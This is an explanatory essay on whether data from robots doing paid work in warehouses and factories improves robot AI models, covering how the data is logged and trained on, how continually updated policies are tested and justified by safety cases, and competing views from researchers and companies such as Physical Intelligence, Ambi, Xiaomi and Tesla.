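# Industrial deployment data and its effects on AI capability and oversight

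## Deployment data and how robots learn from it

Industrial deployment data is the records robots produce while doing real work in factories and warehouses. Developers use these records to train the AI models that control the robots, then send the improved models back to the same machines. This practice is new. For decades, engineers mostly wrote a robot's behavior by hand, building a mathematical model of the system and designing a controller around it. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as efficient in structured and predictable settings but slow to adapt, since someone has to reprogram the robot when the task changes. Even one task often took weeks or months of on-site programming, according to *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026).

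A robot that learns gets its behavior from examples. Good examples are scarce, and Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that there is no public stock of robot data to match the text on the internet. Working robots look like an attractive source because they produce examples while doing jobs that customers already pay for.

A robot arm that packs boxes in a warehouse moves the items in an order from a bin to a box, then passes the box on. This is difficult because the items vary: a glass bottle, a shoebox with a loose lid and a T-shirt in a slippery bag all need different grips. Robots already do this kind of work commercially. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that develops AI models for robots, published an account by its partner Ultra, whose machines package online orders in warehouses across the United States. When the model has trouble, Ultra's remote staff step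 in, and the company uses the records of those moments to train the next version.

### What a working robot records

The basic record pairs what the robot sensed with what it did. The two-armed robots used at Physical Intelligence in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) have one camera between the arms and another on each wrist. The log also holds joint and gripper positions, which the system controls 50 times a second. Some arms also measure force, which matters when a bottle starts to slip or a box flap resists. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, lists force and touch among the signals that online data does not supply at the scale robots need.

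A *rollout* is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes an experiment with up to 96 robots, a rollout is a list of observations and actions, one pair for each time step, with a single mark at the end for success or failure. For the packing arm, a success mark might mean that the right item ended up in the right box, undamaged. If a person takes over partway through, the log also contains an *intervention*, which consists of the situation in which the robot was failing and the corrective action.

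Some figures about robot activity do not measure this kind of data. For example, Kahn reports that the warehouse-robot company Nomagic's fleet completes millions of successful picks a month. How much a developer can learn from those picks depends on whether the company kept the images, actions and outcomes, and on how many of the picks were nearly identical.

### Deployment data, purpose-collected data and simulation

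*Deployment data* comes from a system doing real work for a user, and it includes successes, failures and human corrections. *Purpose-collected data* comes from people creating examples for training. Public claims about "real-world data" often don't distinguish between the two.

The standard way to collect data on purpose is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely through a task while the system records everything. The examples fit the robot closely because the robot itself made the movements. But each hour of data takes a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the gripper is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Handheld grippers avoid some of these problems. A person carries a sensor-equipped gripper into an ordinary room and does the task directly, with a natural sense of touch. *Are Foundation Models the Route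 to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that this method suits only tasks that such a simple gripper can do, and that a robot may be unable to reproduce some of the motions.

*Simulation* replaces the physical robot with software. Developers use it to generate artificial camera views and sensor readings and let thousands of virtual robots practice at once. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how the company Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid robot attempt to walk millions of times, then installed the resulting model on a physical robot, which could also walk. Packing is harder to simulate because it depends so much on how a soft bag deforms or two sheets of cardboard stick together, and a simulator only approximates such contact.

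*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges these sources by how easily they grow and how directly a robot can use them. Real-robot data is at the narrow top, followed by handheld-gripper data, video of people at work, simulation and, at the wide base, general images and text from the web. Generally, the easier a source is to expand, the less it contains about how a particular robot should move. The paper's short definition of the top layer covers movements that people teleoperate or script on the target robot, so a company could advertise a large stock of real-robot data without having any deployment data.

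Researchers use the word "deployment" loosely too. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots acted on their own, but operators reset the scene and marked each outcome. This is closer to supervised practice than to a night shift at a customer's site, where a dropped item stays on the floor until someone picks it up.

### Policies and the models behind them

A *policy* is the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Developers used to train one from scratch for each task. Many now start from a foundation model, which is a large neural network trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. A *robot foundation model* is one whose training includes varied physical data, so developers can adapt it to particular robots and jobs.

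Much current work uses a *vision-language-action model*, or *VLA*, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. Amin and colleagues' VLA receives camera images, the robot's current position and a written request such as "make me an espresso". It produces a short text naming the next step, then a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands. The packing arm would work the same way. The model would take the arm's camera views and the instruction to put the bottle in the box, and output a short movement. The arm would carry it out, and the model would run again on new images.

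Training happens in stages, starting with a broad one called *pretraining*. Amin and colleagues pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot, along with images and text from the web. *Post-training* then fits the model to particular tasks, often by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train it on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

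Deployment data can be used in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned models for Ultra's packing work from two starting points, one pretrained with Ultra's data and one without it. Fine-tuning on a customer's data changes that customer's version, while adding the data to pretraining changes the base from which other versions start, so packing records might in principle help a robot that folds laundry. When data from one task, site or robot improves performance on another, the improvement is called *transfer*.

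### Three ways to learn from work

The simplest method is to imitate demonstrations. A developer gives the model the images and robot position from one moment of a recording, has it predict the next action, and adjusts it to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did. Repeating this over many recordings produces a policy that behaves roughly like the demonstrator. A well-known weakness is that errors compound. If the packing arm closes its gripper slightly too far to the left, it ends up in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. Amin and colleagues add that pure imitation can at best match the demonstrations.

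Imitating interventions addresses the compounding errors because the person takes over where the policy goes wrong, so the new examples cover the gaps in the old ones. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes an early system built on this idea. It trains on the deployment record by weighted imitation, using the interventions to weight each part of the record. Somebody has to watch the robots and be ready to take control. Amin and colleagues found that taking over is disruptive, that even experts correct with uneven quality, and that interventions do little to improve subtler properties such as overall speed.

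*Reinforcement learning* uses the outcome of each attempt, so the robot can learn from actions that no person supplied. Amin and colleagues used a simple scoring rule: every time step subtracts one point, a failure subtracts a large fixed penalty, and a successful finish subtracts nothing further. From past rollouts they trained a second model, the value function, to predict the remaining score from any given moment. Comparing that prediction with what followed shows whether an action left the robot better or worse off than expected. They trained the policy on both good and bad actions, each labeled as good or bad, and then ran it with the label set to "good". For the packing arm, a grip that quickly leads to a packed bottle would count as good, and one that leads to a long struggle would not, even if the bottle was eventually packed.

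Researchers mix these methods in practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* combines imitation with outcome labels by training the policy to imitate the fleet's successful runs. It uses the few seconds before each failure to find similar moments in the successful runs, and the policy trains on those moments more often. The policy never imitates the failed actions. Amin and colleagues use all three sources, starting with demonstrations and then adding autonomous attempts and human corrections.

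### One turn of the loop

Deployment yields data, the data improves the model, and the better model is deployed more widely. The industry calls this *data feedback loop* a data flywheel. In *Data Pyramid and Data Flywheel for Robotic Foundation Models*, Zhu predicts that widespread deployment will eventually invert the pyramid, making real-world data the largest source.

Suppose the warehouse operator runs version 7 of a policy on twenty packing arms for a week and logs their rollouts. The rollouts then need labels. People can watch the recordings and mark each attempt, as they did in the work of Amin and colleagues, but an automatic check takes less labor where the job provides one. *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for a robot that scanned shelves in a Stanford library for two weeks. Software compared each title and call number that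 the model read with the library's catalog, checked the order of neighboring books, and discarded readings that did not match well enough. A packing station might use a barcode scanner and a scale in the same way, though a scale would not detect a crushed corner.

The next step is retraining. Each time, Grannen and colleagues fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the data gathered so far, rather than continuing from the latest version (here, version 7). Amin and colleagues also restart from the pretrained model, which they found helps avoid drift over several rounds.

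The operator should then test the candidate, version 8, against version 7 before sending it to the arms. The test should confirm that version 8 does better on last week's failures and catch any *regression*, a loss of performance or safety on something that worked before the update. For example, version 8 might handle slippery bags well but be rougher with glass than version 7 was. The loops published by Grannen and colleagues and by Amin and colleagues include no pass-or-fail test between retraining and the next round of collection. Researchers who evaluate their models separately can do without one, but a warehouse with people nearby needs it.

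Systems vary a good deal in how often they update the robots' policy from deployment data. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), the robots work in rounds, and the data and intervention labels from each round train the policy for the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, object that such cycles cannot use new experience immediately, which slows adaptation. Their system trains while the robots work and periodically sends the fleet updated versions. Both are forms of *continual learning*, which means repeatedly updating a model from new data after release. Periodic retraining leaves an obvious pause for testing. Updating during operation shortens or removes that pause, and robots doing the same task may run different versions at the same time, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* allows.

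Developers also choose how widely to share a model. Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks on a fleet of 16 robots, so each robot's experience helps train the policy they all use. Amin and colleagues instead fine-tuned a common base model separately for each task. A warehouse company could similarly use one packing policy at every site or tune one for each. A shared policy spreads both improvements and regressions from one site to the others. Separate tuning keeps a regression at one site, but the company then has many different systems to test.

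### Evaluations and safety cases

An *evaluation* measures how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions, and its result applies only to the version tested. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 120 trials of each policy on a task, split between two robots that had supplied no training data, which guards against a policy that works only on familiar machines. The definition of success matters as much as the number of trials. Amin and colleagues counted a box-assembly trial as a success only if a flat sheet of cardboard became an assembled and stacked box in under 600 seconds. They also measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because a robot that always succeeds but works slowly may be of little use. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* reports the policy's success without human intervention separately from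 the combined success of robot and human. A customer who sees only the combined figure could easily mistake it for the robot's own.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the packing arm, the main claim might be that people can work at the next bench without serious risk of injury. Narrower claims would support it: a separate controller caps the arm's speed whatever the policy commands, the arm stops when someone reaches in, and the policy rarely drops heavy items. Engineers can support the first two by inspecting and testing equipment that a policy update does not change. The third depends on tests of the policy, so an update can undermine it. Some companies already separate the learned part from the protective part. Kahn reports that Nomagic keeps its older robotics software running around its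 VLA to catch errors and enforce safety. A developer that expects frequent updates can also seek approval for a *change control plan*, which specifies in advance which changes the developer may make, how it must test each one, and when it needs a new review.

Anyone deciding how much weight to give this way of building robots faces two questions. The first is whether data from working robots improves AI models faster than purpose-collected data and simulation would on their own, and how strong the public evidence for this is. The second is what an evaluation or safety case can still establish about a system that keeps changing after release.

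## The case that deployment drives capability

The people who argue most strongly that working robots will supply the data AI needs mostly have something to sell. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. AgiBot and Figure make robots. Physical Intelligence develops models, and its co-founder Karol Hausman says the company doesn't yet know whether it will sell models, robots or complete systems. These advocates also disagree about how much conventional engineering a robot needs.

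### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) compares the data used to train chatbots with the data available for robots. Goldberg estimates that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. For illustration, someone reading day and night at 240 words a minute would need about 89,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

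Goldberg estimates that the largest reported teleoperated robot dataset contains about one year of data, which many people and robots collected in under a year. At that pace, collecting as much data as chatbots were trained on would take 100,000 years.

This comparison of quantities is rough, and it is a poor forecast because the pace of data collection can change. If 100,000 robots worked around the clock, they would record 100,000 years of data in one year. Nobody knows how an hour of robot data compares with an hour of reading. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because their task is harder, but VLAs start from networks already trained on internet data, so they might need less. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg predicts only that capable humanoid robots are more than ten years away.

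Goldberg doubts that the usual sources will close the gap. Teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. However, researchers cannot recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images, and Goldberg doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future.

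The remaining source of data is robots at work. Industry already has thousands of them, but companies save little of the data, and a welding robot that repeats one motion all day wouldn't add much variety. General-purpose robots would record varied data, but they don't exist yet. Goldberg proposes starting with a job like package sorting, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly stay the same, and making a robot good enough that customers will buy it.

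Goldberg argues for combining learned modules with conventional engineering, meaning methods based on geometry and physics, such as algorithms that plan an arm's path or estimate an object's position from noisy sensors. Engineers can test, repair and replace each module separately. The combination makes the robot reliable enough to earn money, and people step in remotely when it fails. The company trains on the resulting data and moves into neighboring jobs, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg accepts that purely learned systems will eventually win, but he sees conventional engineering as the way to get robots working and collecting data before investors lose patience.

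Goldberg reports that Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 more years. The plan therefore needs fleets far larger than Ambi's, or robots that learn from far less data than chatbots did.

### The replies in Science Robotics

On the same day, the journal published *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), based on a debate that Goldberg moderated at a robotics conference in Atlanta. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Rus said physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the set of demonstrations grew, the robot began recovering from errors in ways engineers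 had previously programmed by hand.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that "work, until they suddenly don't", a serious problem where safety is at stake. Billard argued that real-world robot data is scarce and tasks vary endlessly, so adding data without structure risks brittle systems. Park said that good models can help researchers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg preferred combining models with data because he had seen robots trained only on raw data struggle with unusual cases that a physics-informed model could predict.

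The debate supports learning from deployment less than it might seem to, because Rus and Tedrake both use data collected specifically for training. Rus's laboratory puts sensors on volunteers while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, and Tedrake's robot learned from demonstrations. Someone could agree with both completely and still conclude that the best plan is to pay people to produce more of this data. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a convert from modular methods, comes closer to Goldberg's position. It predicts that data collection by people will reach its limits and that robots will eventually improve from data they gather on their own.

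Physical Intelligence wants to collect deployment data without relying on traditional engineering. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Hausman argues that dividing a robot's work into perception, planning and control failed because the fixed interfaces between the parts broke down. Hausman also thinks that building known physics into a model limits what it can learn, and worries that a robotics company that picks one application starts cutting corners to serve it and ends up doing nothing else. Goldberg's plan starts with choosing a single application. Sergey Levine, another founder of Physical Intelligence, is closer to Goldberg on this point, and told an interviewer that the more narrowly a company defines the job, the sooner its robots can be deployed and start learning.

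### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

Goldberg's argument is mostly about the quantity of data. The developers add that a policy's own attempts show where its small errors compound, while a demonstration shows what a skilled person does. Amin and colleagues say that demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Hausman reports that collecting more demonstrations in the same way stopped improving performance on the three tasks in that work.

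Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg gives the example of a robot assembling chocolate boxes. The robot was doing well until a new shipment of poorly perforated cardboard arrived. The sheets stuck together, and the robot put two on the table at once. An ordinary simulator would have supplied one clean sheet at a time, so the problem would never have come up. From this experience, the robot learned to separate the sheets and put the extra one back.

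The sticky cardboard is a good argument for working at the real site, but a person recording demonstrations there that week would have encountered it too. Springenberg's coffee example is better evidence for learning from the policy's own attempts. The robot pressed the ground coffee so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, and 30 to 50 episodes of human correction made it gentler, though a laboratory could have collected those corrections without a customer.

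The main advantage of having a customer is that it lowers the cost of data. Hausman calls the cost of data from deployed robots "basically negative" because someone is paying for the work. Hausman therefore expects demonstrations, simulation and human video to matter mainly in a "bootstrap phase", after which deployment will supply more data than the internet does. The cost is negative only if revenue exceeds what the company spends on remote helpers, labeling and repairs. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) notes that fully automated feedback loops are very rare and that businesses built on them keep paying to gather, clean and secure the data.

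Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at AgiBot, argue that a fleet of robots meets many tasks, objects and rare failures, while any one robot meets only a small part of the conditions a product will face. Some earlier systems kept only the best runs, but Wang and colleagues also train on failures, retries and partial progress, since a spill late in brewing tea may come from a bad grasp minutes earlier. They expect the robots' shared policy to improve as fleets grow, but their own fleet was small, so this is still a prediction for homes, stores and factories.

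Figure makes a more modest claim, that its deployment at BMW produced "key learnings" it can use to prepare its next robot, Figure 03. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its humanoid spent 11 months at a plant in South Carolina and ran for more than 1,250 hours, with sheet-metal loading as its first job. The lessons may concern hardware or maintenance as much as training data, so a manufacturer can learn a lot from a deployment that doesn't improve its AI model.

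One objection is that chatbots have hundreds of millions of users but have not learned every job from them. Patel raised this with Levine in 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine replied that developers of language models already study how people use them and adjust the models, so a feedback loop exists with people in it. Robots may also have an advantage, because their mistakes are easier to see. A person may never notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but a badly folded shirt is obvious and the robot can try again. Levine contrasts this with driving, where a mistake may be too dangerous to learn from. His reply works well for robots that handle laundry and cardboard boxes, but less well for a robot moving heavy parts near people.

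### When a data lead compounds

Even if deployment improves a robot, a rival might catch up easily. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study when it can. They model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price for the same customers over many periods. In each period, one firm wins all the customers.

A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. Here s is its value without any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already sold, and f is its learning curve, which rises until the firm has learned all it can from data. The entrant wins if

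s_E − s_I ≥ Δ, where Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)].

The sum runs over all future periods, j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each curve stays flat once learning stops. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight firms give to the next period relative to the current one. So Δ is the incumbent's learning advantage averaged over the future, if each firm won every period from now on. It is also the amount by which the entrant's basic product must be better than the incumbent's.

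In this model, the firm that wins the current period also wins every later one, and its advantage grows until it has nothing left to learn. But the current leader doesn't always win. For example, suppose δ is 0.9, the incumbent has three periods of past sales and the entrant has none, and each period of sales adds one unit of value until learning stops.

| Learning stops after | Δ | What the entrant needs |
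|---|---|---|
| 3 periods for both firms | 0.56 | A basic product at least 0.56 better |
| 20 periods for both firms | 2.59 | A basic product at least 2.59 better |
| 3 periods for the incumbent, 6 for the entrant | −1.22 | A basic product no more than 1.22 worse |

The same head start is worth nearly five times as much when learning continues longer. In the last row, the entrant wins without any data because it can learn more. It sells cheaply at first, even below cost, to gain the customers it needs.

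*Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, compares smart thermostats with driver assistance. Thermostats quickly learn what a household likes, so rivals can catch up after modest use. In driver assistance, going from 90% to 99.99% accuracy takes much more data and is worth a great deal because lives depend on it. Robotics could resemble either. If a factory needs a robot to work almost every time, the company that has seen the largest number of rare failures has a lasting advantage. Hausman, however, says 95% reliability is fine for many tasks, such as folding laundry at home. That makes it easier to start deploying, but by Hagiu and Wright's reasoning it also makes the leader easier to match.

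A lead also shrinks if the data goes out of date, or if rivals can copy the resulting improvements or buy substitute data. Robot developers can buy demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence releases some of its models openly, which gives competitors a better starting point.

Who benefits from the learning also matters. *Across-user learning* uses one customer's data to improve the product for everyone, while *within-user learning* improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. If a packing robot learns to grip slippery bags, every warehouse may benefit, but learning one warehouse's unusual box sizes helps only that warehouse. Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave but doesn't help the seller win new ones. In the model, Δ is the same for both kinds, but the winner earns less from within-user learning because customers foresee becoming dependent and insist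 on a lower price.

A company is in the strongest position when it can learn both within and across users. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found in Yahoo search data that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient. A robot company may not be able to do both, because customers may forbid it to pool their data, which limits it to learning within each customer's data.

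Expectations can also favor the leader. A warehouse that buys a robot and receives updates for years benefits if other warehouses buy the same robot. Hagiu and Wright show that if buyers expect the incumbent to win, it can win even when the entrant would have created more value. Talk of an unstoppable data flywheel could therefore help a company sell robots even if the flywheel is weak. Their model assumes that more sales lead to a better product, so it can't show how strong the flywheel is.

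### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a policy should improve more when more robots contribute data, even if each works for the same amount of time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tests this by varying the size of the fleet. A larger fleet adds both data and variety, so comparing many robots working briefly with a few working longer would help separate the two effects. The gains should also continue as fleets grow, since an early plateau would let smaller competitors catch up.

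Data from one site should also help at sites that contributed none. Without this transfer, a company with a hundred customers has a hundred small loops instead of one large one. Springenberg said that learning to press coffee better had not made the robot better at folding boxes, and called the method a "repeatable recipe" for improving one task at a time. Springenberg did see some transfer between tasks in the model that predicts success or failure, which improved when it trained on data from more tasks. Transfer between sites should be easier to find than transfer between jobs, because two packing stations have far more in common than pressing coffee and folding boxes do.

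The boldest prediction is that the first company to deploy will pull further ahead. A rival with similar robots that spends the same amount on teleoperation and simulation should fall steadily behind. If the rival keeps up, deployment data may still be worth collecting, but deploying first would not give a company a lasting lead.

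## The case that most industrial data adds little

In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* (Paxton, 2026), the roboticist Chris Paxton argues that working robots mostly record the same thing over and over. If so, a company that never deploys a robot could easily keep up with companies that do. Paxton accepts that deployments matter because they bring in revenue, but thinks their data is worth less than the industry believes.

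Paxton cites a shorter post by Kyle Vedder of Physical Intelligence that makes similar points. According to *Moneyball for Physical AI* (Garg, 2026), Vedder argues that the workplaces willing to pay for early robots are the ones with little variation. Animesh Garg, who took part in the Atlanta debate, develops the same idea mathematically.

Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Vedder's employer, Physical Intelligence, offers general-purpose models that customers fine-tune with their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), so it benefits if people believe that broad pretraining matters most. But Hausman, at the same company, favors deployment, so working there doesn't determine a person's view. Garg remarks that each camp in robotics has a theory of data under which its own part of the business is the most valuable.

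### Why paying jobs teach robots so little

Paxton starts with the success rate customers will accept, and puts it at 97% to 99.9% or higher for most useful work. The reason, according to *Fifty Failures a Day*, is that a warehouse robot that is 95% reliable and runs a thousand times a day fails fifty times, and someone has to walk over and sort out each failure.

The success rate a robot needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a success earns v and a failure costs k. Ignoring the price of the robot, the work breaks even at a success rate of k / (k + v). If a failure costs as much as nine successes earn, the robot needs 90%. If a failure stops a production line and wipes out the earnings from 999 successes, it needs 99.9%. This is why Hausman can accept 95% for laundry while a car factory can't. Garg quotes a rule of thumb that a company can start deploying at 95%, with people handling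 the errors, and makes a profit at 99.5%.

The easiest way to reach such a rate is to constrain the task. The operator of the packing arm could send it only boxed goods and leave glass bottles and slippery bags to people. The success rate would rise immediately, even though the model had learned nothing, and the arm's logs would no longer include the items it most needed to practice on.

Paxton then argues that practice on a constrained task is little help with the next one, because there are so many possible situations. Describing the position of a mobile robot with two arms takes at least 18 numbers: four for the body, six for each hand and one for each gripper. Every object nearby adds six more. If each number could take just ten values, a scene would have 10^24 possible arrangements with one object and 10^48 with five. A robot that always handles the same part in the same fixture encounters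 only a tiny fraction of them.

The calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since most arrangements never matter, as Paxton says, and a neural network doesn't need training on every one. It applies equally to teleoperation and simulation, which can't cover 10^48 arrangements either. The calculation is therefore a good argument for collecting varied data, but it counts against deployment only where deployment is repetitive.

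Garg explains why a constrained task can still look like a success for the data feedback loop. In research on language models, the part of a model's error that more data can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−4/d), where n is the amount of data and d is, loosely, the number of independent ways the data varies. Halving that error takes 16 times as much data when d is 16, but only four times as much when d is 8. Constraining the task lowers d, so the robot improves faster while learning about less of the world. Garg calls this the "convergence trap". He is applying a result about language models to robots, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

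*Many Small Steps for Robot, One Giant Leap for Mankind*, which Evan Beard of the robot maker Standard Bots wrote with McCormick, had already argued for deploying robots early instead of waiting for one giant leap in capability. Garg objects that this strategy assumes without proof that robots at work will meet enough new situations to learn many tasks. Some jobs are more promising than others. In packing, for example, a warehouse can choose which items go to the robot but not what customers order, so the work still varies. How much a company can learn from a job therefore depends on how much variation remains after its engineers have made the job easy enough for a robot to do commercially.

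### How quickly the failures run out

Even on a single task, a robot produces fewer failures to learn from as it improves. The table assumes 60 attempts an hour.

| Success rate | Failures per hour from one robot | Average time between failures | Robots needed for six failures an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 98% | 1.2 | 50 minutes | 5 |
| 99.5% | 0.3 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 |
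| 99.9% | 0.06 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100 |

The obvious reply to Paxton is that a company with a large fleet doesn't run out of failures. As the last column shows, a hundred robots that succeed 99.9% of the time produce as many failures as one that succeeds 90% of the time. But each failure takes a hundred times as many hours of robot work to find, and someone has to pick it out from 999 successes.

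Deployment also has to produce enough examples of the particular failure that needs fixing. Springenberg's robot needed 30 to 50 corrected episodes to stop pressing coffee too hard. Suppose a packing arm succeeds 99.9% of the time, and a tenth of its failures are the same mistake. The mistake happens once in 10,000 attempts, so at one attempt a minute, a single arm would need almost a year of nonstop work to collect 50 examples. A hundred arms would need about three and a half days. A person who had seen the mistake once could probably recreate it on a test bench and record 50 corrections in an afternoon. In that case, deployment would reveal the problem, but the data used to fix it would come from the test bench. Paxton similarly says that correcting a failure as it happens never fully explores it.

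Garg compares deployment data to an oil well that flows strongly at first and then declines. In his formula, the useful data from n attempts is

U(n) = U₀ + ΔU × (1 − e^(−n/n_c)),

where U₀ is the starting value, ΔU is the most that deployment on this task can add, and n_c sets how quickly the well runs dry. If n_c were 10,000 attempts, one robot running nonstop would get 63% of the possible gain in a week and 95% in three weeks. A hundred robots doing the same job would reach 95% in five hours, and would then be stuck at the same plateau. On this account a larger fleet helps in the long run only if its robots meet different things. This is an assumption about the shape of the curve, which experiments that vary the size of a fleet can test.

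With the reinforcement learning used by Amin and colleagues, which compares fast successes with slow ones, a robot that hardly ever fails can still learn to work faster. Garg therefore goes too far in saying that routine successes are worth nothing, but he is right that adding every recording to the training set can do harm. He cites an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a language model perform like a model half its size. A developer can avoid much of this harm by filtering out near-duplicates, but that means discarding most of what the fleet recorded.

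### Xiaomi's nuts and Tesla's miles

Paxton's main example is a humanoid robot that installs self-tapping nuts on two sides at once in a car factory owned by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. In its first trial, in March 2026, the robot worked autonomously for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*. It also kept up with the line's fastest pace of one cycle every 76 seconds. If each cycle was one attempt, the trial had about 140 attempts and 14 failures. The company's engineers say a factory can't accept the thousands of failures that a laboratory can. This helps Paxton's case, because a robot needs failures to learn from.

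On July 14, Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, announced that the rate had reached 98%. Ifeng Tech's *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026) reports his post and Xiaomi's statement that the robot was now one percentage point behind human workers. Paxton calls the result impressive but takes the four months as a sign that policies become useful slowly. The progress could equally be called fast, because the failure rate fell by about four-fifths. At the same pace of work, the robot would now fail about once an hour, so the next percentage point will be harder to gain.

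It is hard to say how much of this came from deployment data. Zhong (2026), in *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」*, credits improvements in perception, control and decision-making as well as data from the production line. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that Xiaomi left out the cycle time, the number of parts and how autonomously the robot worked. The July test may have been easier or harder than March's.

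The robot also started two new jobs, sorting side panels for the center console and folding parts bins, and succeeded 90% of the time in each. Xin (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*, takes this as proof that its skills transfer between tasks. But the nut job began at almost exactly the same success rate. If experience with nuts had helped, the robot should have needed less training to reach 90% in the new jobs, and success rates alone can't show whether it did.

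By November, Xiaomi's robots had completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). The latest figure for nuts was still the 98% from July. Maxam also reports that Xiaomi pretrained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on 100,000 hours of real-world robot data. One robot working day and night from the March trial until the article was published would have recorded only about 6,300 hours, so unless Xiaomi had many robots in the factory, most of the 100,000 hours came from somewhere else.

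Paxton uses Tesla as an example of a company with far more data. Paxton says that millions of miles of driving data did not by themselves produce a working robotaxi, and that in mid-2026 Tesla was running robotaxis in cities such as Austin with drivers who could step in. This is good evidence that a huge amount of ordinary driving data isn't enough, but weaker evidence against deployment data as a whole, because the records of those drivers stepping in are deployment data too. As Paxton describes it, Tesla responded to the shortfall by collecting a more useful kind of data.

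### Jobs that need no loop and jobs that could sustain one

Some factory jobs vary so little that a developer can prepare a robot for nearly every situation before it starts work. Paxton gives the example of a Sanctuary AI robot that inserts plugs. If the plug, socket and surroundings hardly change, demonstrations can cover the few situations that occur, and a small policy is enough. The robot may then work well for years without learning anything from its job, so the productive use of robots in a factory is not evidence of a data feedback loop.

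This works only as long as the job stays the same. Springenberg's box-folding robot was also doing well until a supplier sent sticky cardboard. Garg allows for such cases, but says deployment data gives a lasting advantage only where conditions keep changing and so keep producing informative failures. A plug-insertion station might need a little new data whenever the factory changes suppliers, but that is closer to maintenance than to a feedback loop that drives general progress.

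Paxton makes exceptions for driving and homes. Driving is one task, but it is so valuable that a company can keep collecting data on it almost indefinitely, and unusual situations keep occurring on the road. Even so, Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet* says that Waymo, the robotaxi company, got the first 90% of the capability fairly quickly and that each later step was harder.

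Homes offer variety across many tasks. Paxton names Weave Robotics and 1X, whose staff can take control remotely when a home robot gets stuck, though Paxton considers this a painful way to collect data. Robots still fail often in homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's claim that its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model that Figure trained without its dataset of human behavior completed 9%. The improvement in this comparison therefore came from recordings of people, before the robots had done any paid work in those homes.

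In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026), the roboticist Eric Jang recalls believing that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' houses, much as Tesla gathered data from drivers. Jang now thinks a model can learn general skills from other sources, including first-person video, and then needs only a small amount of data from the actual robot. If that is right, companies may not need a large fleet in homes to build a robot that works there, though they may still need one to find the rare failures that remain.

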